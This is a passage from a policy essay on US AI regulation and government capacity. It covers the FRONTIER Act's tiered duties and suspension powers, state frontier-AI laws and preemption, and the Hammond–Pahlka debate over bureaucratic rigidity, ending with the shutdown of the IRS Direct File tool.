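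The FRONTIER Act is broader. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two other members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It puts the heaviest duties on the biggest companies, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; tell the government about critical safety incidents |
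| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Give a government-licensed verifier access to records at any time |

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk in a model would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. In the hospital case, the two orders could delay the release by about four and a half months. Wilful violations would be crimes, and fines for a single violation could reach $10 million a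 day, or $450 million if a company ignored a provisional order for the full 45 days.

The act would regulate the government as well as the companies, which addresses part of what conservatives fear about such a power. A company subject to an order could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify it, and then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer might reasonably prefer this to an export control imposed with 90 minutes' notice.

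The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a great deal of expertise that the government doesn't have. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. To license a verifier, that official would have to find "every element" of its plan adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which even its developers would struggle to judge. The new office would also compete with developers and verifiers for the same few experts. If it hired too few, it would have to approve verifiers largely on trust.

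The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, which repeats the mistake in SB 1047. If a company learned to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

A June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, covered CAISI and developers' duties in a single title, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act and Obernolte's CAISI bill now cover them separately. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, companies would have to send reports to an office that might lack the staff to understand them. With only the CAISI bill, the staff would still have to rely on companies to grant access voluntarily.

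### State laws

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Illinois has a similar law, the only one of the three to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has only told its officials to study independent verification.

Publication requirements need little state capacity, because academics, journalists and rival companies can read the documents. Winter and Bullock think states generally lack the capacity to handle confidential technical reports securely, and would leave those to the federal government. Illinois needs auditors who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies they audit, and such auditors are harder to find.

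The administration has tried to remove state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them and threatened some of the states' federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A federal agency with good information could make a few of these laws redundant. But removing a disclosure rule before the government has another way to learn the same facts leaves officials knowing less, which conflicts with the goal of a more capable state.

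Winter and Bullock would let Congress override state laws once it has decided on its own approach, even if that approach is to deregulate. The original FRONTIER Act broadly follows this advice, since it would block new state duties only in the three areas it covers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting.

Republicans disagree about this as well. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. On a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith 2026), he accepted that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objected to overriding state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI." On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade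 group, argued that inconsistent state rules would be hardest on small businesses. He has a point about consumer products, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly affect a handful of very rich companies.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes new regulation more likely, but they would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto legislation until January 2029. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

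The change has already affected the FRONTIER Act. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If he drops out, the bill may pass the House more easily in January but lose the Republican support it needs to become law.

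Other proposals go much further. Crowell & Moring describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from its risks, so any delay in setting up the agency would prolong the pause. Senator Mark Warner's more modest plan would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, lead model testing and verification, so the plan would depend on the same small pool of experts.

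Democrats can do some things without Trump's signature. Even if Congress passes no AI law, its committees can compel companies and agencies to provide documents and testimony. Incoming chairs have promised to use this power, though they need staff who know what to ask. Democrats will also have more influence over CAISI's budget. States may move faster than Congress, since Democrats flipped six governorships and took full control of six more state governments.

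### How to classify a proposal

The label on a proposal is a poor guide to what it does. "Voluntary" programmes can carry heavy penalties, and "preparation" can include compulsory reports. Three questions give a better answer:

1. **Who can compel what?** Find out whether the law requires a company to do anything, and separate handing over information from changing or withholding a model.
2. **What triggers action?** It might be a planned release, an accident, a test result or an official's judgment. Someone must be able to detect the trigger in time.
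3. **What happens if a company refuses?** Look for fines, a ban or the loss of contracts, including penalties that appear nowhere in the proposal.

A proposal that gives no one new power to compel developers treats capacity as a substitute for regulation. One that lets officials compel information but not stop a release treats capacity as preparation for regulation. One that lets them do both treats capacity and regulation as complements.

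| Measure | New power to compel | Trigger | If a company refuses | Role of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | The company's own reviewers | No legal penalty | Substitute |
| Super Intelligence Force | None | Risks it identifies | Existing law applies | Substitute |
| State frontier laws | Published safety policies; audits in Illinois | Developing a large enough model | Civil penalties | Preparation |
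| Gottheimer-Lawler bill | Access to models, and changes the NSA recommends | A release or substantial change | Generally no deployment | Complement |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports, audits and suspension | An incident or imminent catastrophic risk | Daily fines, and prosecution for wilfully defying an order | Complement |

The question about refusal needs the most care because the real penalty for refusing may not be written down, as Anthropic found when it rejected the Pentagon's contract terms.

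A proposal can also move from one category to another. Trump's June 2 order uses capacity as a substitute for regulation, since companies can choose whether to submit their models for testing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would take that step by making testing mandatory, with the same agency and the same initial 30-day period.

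## How the conservative case differs from progressive ones

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so conservatives who want better-staffed agencies will need partners on the left. The potential partners fall into two groups. Reform liberals want government to follow fewer procedures, so that public programmes reach people sooner. Labour-minded and anti-monopoly progressives want agencies to employ their own technologists, protect workers from automation and depend less on large technology companies. Samuel Hammond agrees with the reform liberals about many methods, while the other progressives often object to his aims as well as his methods.

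### Two arguments on the left

In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) argued that bad public services damage democracy. She cited the political scientist Joe Soss, who found in the 1990s that people who claimed means-tested benefits became less likely to vote, because they assumed the rest of government worked like the welfare office. Other reform liberals emphasize different failures. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, thinks liberals rely too heavily on procedure to make agencies legitimate. In *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson blame shortages of housing and clean energy partly on rules that liberals wrote.

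Erie Meyer, the first employee of the U.S. Digital Service, is more suspicious of AI. In FedScoop's *When philanthropy mandates AI solutions, taxpayers pay the price*, she complains that technology billionaires' charities will pay for government reform only if the project uses AI. Her counterexample comes from Veterans Affairs, where many duplicate health care applications had made a backlog worse. Her team watched veterans use the form and saw them press "submit" repeatedly because they couldn't tell it had worked. One line of code fixed the problem. Meyer would also rather abolish a needless form than use AI to help people fill it in, which most deregulators would support.

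Pahlka replied that philanthropy should fund AI in government. According to Johnson's *The Responsible AI Cage*, she argued that people who use AI to understand medical bills and leases now expect more from public offices, and that AI coding tools could reduce agencies' dependence on vendors. Johnson answers that the companies selling AI created much of that expectation. He may be right, but a benefits office that receives thousands of AI-written claims has to deal with them whoever created the demand.

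The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, rejects more of the project. Its *Consulting the Record* argues that AI, as organisations now use it, makes ordinary people's lives worse and concentrates power. The institute's *The Fusing of AI Firms and the State* accuses the federal government of keeping power among a few firms through exclusive purchasing and land deals. "Exclusive" is too strong for the $1 chatbot offers, since GSA signed with several competitors, though all of them were very large.

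Some progressives therefore want public AI, meaning models or computing centres that a government or public university owns and runs. Switzerland's public universities released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025, and California began planning a public computing cluster under SB 53. With its own model, an agency could inspect the training data and keep working if a supplier raised its price. But frontier models are extremely expensive to train, and a public model that fell behind would widen the adoption gap that worries Hammond. It would be cheaper for agencies to run openly available models on their own machines. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) also wants public money for computing, but for classified data centres built with private companies.

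Worker protection is the issue that most clearly divides the left. In ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*, a 2026 podcast interview, Pahlka described a New York law that stops the state from changing a public servant's job because of AI. She understood the motive but thought the law was a terrible mistake, because it could make government fall even further behind private organisations. A union could fairly reply that people who expect to lose their jobs to AI won't help make it work. Brookings supports that reply, concluding that DOGE made adoption harder by presenting AI as a way to cut staff.

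### The Hammond-Pahlka debate

Hammond and Pahlka both spoke on the San Francisco conference panel that Statecraft published. The panel probably took place between late September 2024, when Pahlka's essay came out, and Trump's return to office in January 2025. Hammond said that writers such as Klein and Matt Yglesias were translating ideas the right already took for granted into terms progressive Democrats could accept. He called the coalition those writers were addressing the main obstacle to state capacity.

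Pahlka saw far more agreement than disagreement, and conceded that Hammond was not "totally wrong" about Klein. But she thought the left was probably right to worry about things he did not, especially whether experts could still give politicians unwelcome advice. The American Mind, a conservative publication, similarly accepts her account of a risk-averse bureaucracy that obstructs even bipartisan goals, but disagrees with her about Schedule F.

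Hammond's claim about translation is half right. Conservatives and libertarians complained about permits and paperwork long before Klein did. But when the host asked him to praise the other side, Hammond called California's pro-housing movement, led mostly by moderate Democrats, arguably the most successful advocacy campaign of the past decade. Reform liberals also want to use the extra capacity for things many conservatives would leave to the market, so they change the idea as they translate it.

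Hammond and Pahlka also explain the government's rigidity differently. Hammond thinks earlier liberals built some of it on purpose, by giving private groups a stake in programmes so that they would fight repeal. His example was the nutrition programme for mothers and young children, in which each state buys baby formula from a single manufacturer. He blamed this design for the formula shortage during the pandemic. But Congress required competitive contracts mainly to get discounts, which weakens his example. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that the main cause was laziness, because legislators and officials kept adding rules and rarely removed any. She has since moved somewhat towards Hammond's view, having learned that "there are constituencies for every dumb thing."

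Patient reformers can fix government dysfunction one office at a time if it is mostly accidental. But if people profit from it, they will defend it, which is why Hammond often prefers to build a new system beside the broken one. Pahlka did not disagree, but warned that this becomes "a very bloody process" unless somebody manages it very well.

### The cascade of rigidity

Pahlka's "cascade of rigidity" describes how a flexible law becomes rigid as it passes down through the layers of government. In her GPS example, a suggestion to use an enterprise service bus, a component that passes messages between programs, became a contract requirement. The bus caused the connection between the ground stations and the satellites to time out.

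Nobody in such a chain has to be foolish. The federal information security law offers a menu of about 300 protective measures, from which a software team should choose the relevant ones. In practice, according to Pahlka, teams routinely have to adopt all 300, which can add months or years. Senior officials usually can't judge which measures matter, and anyone who approves a shorter list will take the blame if hackers get in. Suppose ten officials must approve the shorter list and each is 90 percent likely to agree. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is only about 35 percent:

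0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The same thing happens in hiring. In 2017, Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, and the team that ran it urged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer rejected his application because the programming tools on his CV didn't resemble the wording of the job description. When the team intervened, someone advised Cable to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and try again. He got the job only after increasingly senior people stepped in. Many officials wrongly believe the law stops engineers from assessing engineers.

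Pahlka expected AI rules to become rigid in the same way. One health official who had heard that AI was risky tried to stop researchers from using "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic data analysis. Consultation could be worse, since agencies take four years on average to make a rule through public notice and comment. Her argument applies to conservative instructions too. If NIST published the tiered security guidance for AI agents that AFPI wants, nervous officials might apply the highest tier to everything.

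Hammond and Pahlka agreed most readily about what Pahlka calls the "Comically Misnamed Paperwork Reduction Act", which requires agencies to get approval before collecting information from the public. In her essay, she says that when President Biden ordered agencies to plan for racial equity, 21 of the 25 agencies in one study reported serious problems with the data they needed. She attributes these problems largely to the act and privacy law, which made the required studies very difficult. Hammond called reform of the act "great and necessary work", but compared the whole system to a hydra that grows three heads for each one a reformer cuts off. Pahlka worried that some on the right still think burdening officials spares the public, though the Republicans she had spoken to were more open to changing the act than she expected.

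Her general remedy is to ask an agency what stops it from doing its job. When congressional staff asked her how to force an agency to perform better, she suggested removing constraints instead, first by giving it a working capital fund so it could move money where it was needed. The fund closely resembles the single Pentagon software fund that AFPI proposes.

### Six points of comparison

Hammond and AFPI do not agree about everything, and neither do the people in the other two columns, so this table shows tendencies:

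| | Hammond and AFPI | Reform liberals | Labour-minded and anti-monopoly progressives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of capacity | Core functions, national security, deregulation | Public programmes that deliver | Public services and a check on corporate power |
| Staff | Outside talent, easier dismissal | Career staff with better hiring and management | Career staff with strong job protection |
| Presidential control | More | Enough to manage, with room for independent advice | Less |
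| Provision | Commercial products | Vendors, under in-house experts who understand the work | In-house teams and some public ownership |
| Courts and procedure | Fewer obstacles | Fewer obstacles, especially to public projects | Keep them as checks on officials and companies |
| Dependence on AGI | High for Hammond, lower for AFPI | Low | Low, with suspicion of the forecasts |

The disagreement over staff is partly about which problem comes first. AFPI emphasises pay and wants managers from private companies, not "career bureaucrats", to lead the U.S. Tech Force fellows. Pahlka thinks conventional wisdom overemphasises pay, because most agencies need far more people who can use existing models than people who can build them. Many agencies don't know their own systems well enough to say what AI should do. When she worked on California's unemployment claims in 2020, none of the department's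 5,000 employees understood how its computer systems worked together, though it had spent 11 years trying to buy a replacement. She would hire product managers first and give each real responsibility for a service. Both sides may be right about different offices. CAISI has to compete with AI companies for researchers, while a benefits office may gain more from one good manager who understands its claims process.

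Some conservatives also value career experts. Kevin Hawickhorst, Hammond's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises early twentieth-century agencies that employed engineers, agronomists and insect specialists, according to ChinaTalk's *America's Civil Service*. In an essay excerpted on American Affairs' *Kevin Hawickhorst*, he argues that "expertise" later came to mean knowing procedures instead of the work. Pahlka admires his historical work and would revive an Eisenhower-era practice of regularly simplifying how offices did their work. On the left, the Federation of American Scientists' *Bureaucracy as Social Hope* combines the two progressive arguments, blaming both overreliance on contractors and accumulated procedure.

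The camps also disagree about vendors. AFPI sees commercial products as the quickest way to catch up. In *AI in government*, a Niskanen Center commentary, Lewis (2026) warns that agencies that outsource their technical work tend to let vendors define the problem as well. Budget rules often stop an agency from keeping what it saves, so it has little reason to bargain when software gets cheaper. Lewis wants civil servants who know enough about AI to decide what to buy, though she does not want government to build everything itself.

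Lewis's case would hold even if AGI never arrived. Hammond told the San Francisco audience that reform might eventually mean "there's no longer a civil service, there are just AIs doing the work." Responding to arguments of this kind in January 2026, Lewis said such a system was very far off. AI has advanced so quickly since then that her estimate already looks doubtful, but her practical point holds up better. Federal retirement files are kept on paper underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania, and even an excellent program for reading them will barely shorten the wait if somebody still has to fetch each one by hand. AFPI's brief refers to an "AI revolution", but training buyers and simplifying budgets would also help with current models.

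Critics warn that officials who rely on forecasts of AGI might dismiss people before the software meant to replace them works. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* lists speculation about AI as one of several justifications for dismantling agencies. Under Hammond's argument for early preparation, an agency could still wait to dismiss people until the software had been shown to work.

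### Direct File

At the end of the San Francisco panel, Hammond said Elon Musk's planned efficiency commission gave him hope, and Pahlka said the same of Direct File, a free online tool for filing federal taxes directly with the IRS. About a year later, Direct File had ended on the order of an official from Musk's team. By then, Pahlka had called DOGE's work "irresponsible transformation" (Kwon 2025, *She co-founded the office that became DOGE. Now, she sees 'irresponsible transformation.'*).

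An internal IRS team built the tool with help from other agencies. It grew quickly from a small base, according to the Treasury's inspector general in TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026) and to the Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025):

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating states | 12 | 25 |
| Taxpayers potentially eligible | 19 million | 32 million |
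| Registered users | 423,000 | 751,000 |
| Accepted returns | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Share of submissions rejected | 27% | 12% |

Pahlka said on the panel that about 90 percent of users gave the tool five stars. The survey in her essay was slightly less positive. In it, 90 percent rated the tool "excellent" or "above average", and 86 percent said it had increased their trust in the IRS. These figures probably overstate satisfaction. TIGTA found that 59 percent of the people who registered in 2025 did not file through the tool, and the IRS did not send them the survey. Some may have found they were ineligible, and others had technical problems.

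The Treasury announced the suspension of Direct File in October 2025. It put the program's cost at $41 million or more, or at least $138 per accepted return. It preferred Free File, a partnership in which companies give free software to people below an income limit. "We have better alternatives," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS ends Direct File, shifts focus to Free File upgrades*. Nextgov's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025) reported that Jason Smith, the Republican chair of the House tax committee, welcomed the change. The National Taxpayers Union's *A Better Way Forward on Tax Filing* objected that supporters called Direct File free when taxpayers were paying for it.

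Direct File's low use is a weak reason to prefer Free File. About 1 percent of eligible taxpayers used Direct File in 2025, but fewer than 3 percent of the 98 million eligible for Free File used it that year, even though Free File had been running since 2003. News reports in February 2025 that Direct File no longer existed probably discouraged some people from using it.

The Treasury's argument about cost is better, though it depends on scale. If the IRS could have processed three million returns for the same $41 million, each would have cost about $14, plus some growth in support costs. TIGTA reports only $16.2 million in spending for the fiscal year up to May 2025, against an estimate of $61.2 million for the full year. Its spending figure covers a different period from the Treasury's, and both leave out some support costs. The Treasury could also point to its volunteer programmes, which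 filed 2.8 million returns with $53 million in grants, or about $19 each, although that excludes the unpaid time of more than 76,000 volunteers.

Supporters of Direct File draw a political lesson from its shutdown. Moynihan (2026), in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*, reports that Sam Corcos, the DOGE official at the IRS, ordered the shutdown after meeting representatives of the private tax industry, whose two largest firms spent more than $7 million on lobbying that year. Moynihan argues that the IRS lost both the ability to offer a good service and the ability to build one. According to an IRS employee, most of the team quit, which surprised Corcos. They had all joined within the past year and expected to lose their jobs in a mass layoff of recent recruits, and no one told them otherwise.

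Smith and Zucker (2026), who both worked on Direct File, conclude in *Reviving Direct File* that the Biden administration launched the program too late for it to gain enough users who would miss it. They want the next sympathetic president to bring it back in the first year and to fill in more of each return from data the IRS already holds. That is technically plausible because the code is still public in the IRS's *Direct File* repository, though rehiring the team would be harder.

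A conservative can consistently want a capable state and decide, as this administration did, that private companies should provide tax software. Losing the team is harder to defend. Conservatives who complain that agencies can't attract good engineers had a team that had just built a working product, and they let it go a few months before announcing the Tech Force.

### Reforms that each side would want under its opponents

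If the two sides differ only over means, each should still support its own reforms when the other side holds power. Hammond said on the panel that this is difficult because Democrats who fear Trump want to constrain the executive, Republicans want to constrain the next Democrat, and the constraints accumulate. Pahlka compared the result to a judgment of Solomon in which both parties would rather nobody have the baby.

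Some reforms pass the test fairly easily. Neither side loses much if its opponents can survey the public quickly or let engineers interview engineers. Both parties voted for faster permits once the bill also made permits harder to revoke. The online passport renewal that Hammond wanted in 2020 arrived under Biden, and Trump kept it. Moynihan thinks it survived because no powerful industry opposed it, so a reform's chances may depend as much on whether an industry loses business as on which party proposed it.

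AFPI's proposals pass this test only in part. AFPI wants Congress to write the chief AI officers and CAISI into law, to protect them from "political turnover." That would give a Democratic president stronger institutions, which suggests a real commitment to capacity. But AFPI also wants the law to bar CAISI from diversity-related work, because a future administration might want that work done. Many progressives think that testing an AI model includes checking whether it treats some groups worse than others, so they disagree with AFPI about what the testing is for.

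The power to dismiss officials is a harder case. Hammond is at least consistent, since he praised Jean Chrétien, a Liberal Canadian prime minister, for cutting the civil service, though the cuts were much smaller than the third he remembered. But a Democratic president could use the same power to remove the senior experts Trump had appointed. Pahlka wants managers under any president to be able to dismiss poor performers, without "massive turnover with every change in administration and a culture of fear." Just Security's *Reinvention Blueprint No. 2* also defends a nonpartisan career service based on merit, while admitting that it has begun to show weaknesses. Pahlka's version would probably survive a change of president better if managers had to prove poor performance but could do so without spending months on each case.

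Reform liberals also face a dilemma over courts and procedure. The kind of lawsuit that delays a railway under a president they like can stop a president they fear from giving tax records to immigration officers. Reform liberals could shorten procedures for government building and spending but keep them for searches, punishment and deportation. Hammond could accept much of that division, though cases such as seizing land for a power line would remain hard.

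Public AI may be the hardest reform for its supporters to keep endorsing. Democrats created the U.S. Digital Service, and Trump turned it into the U.S. DOGE Service. A president could take control of a publicly owned chatbot just as easily and decide how it answered political questions. Gordon and Kleiman (2025), in *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power*, accuse DOGE of this kind of centralisation and want AI to bring more public input into government instead. Supporters could put the model under universities or an independent board, but voters would then have less control over it, and voter control was part of the reason for public ownership.

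Hammond and Pahlka therefore differ mainly over means, especially how much independence officials should keep from the president. Labour-minded and anti-monopoly progressives differ from conservatives over ends, because they want the state to provide more itself and to restrain the companies that AFPI wants it to buy from. But Pahlka also disagrees over ends with supporters of Medicaid work requirements. She says the requirements are meant to make the system work badly so that fewer people claim benefits, while supporters see work as a fair condition for public help. A capable agency could check people's working hours automatically or enrol everyone eligible without a form, but Congress would have to decide which.
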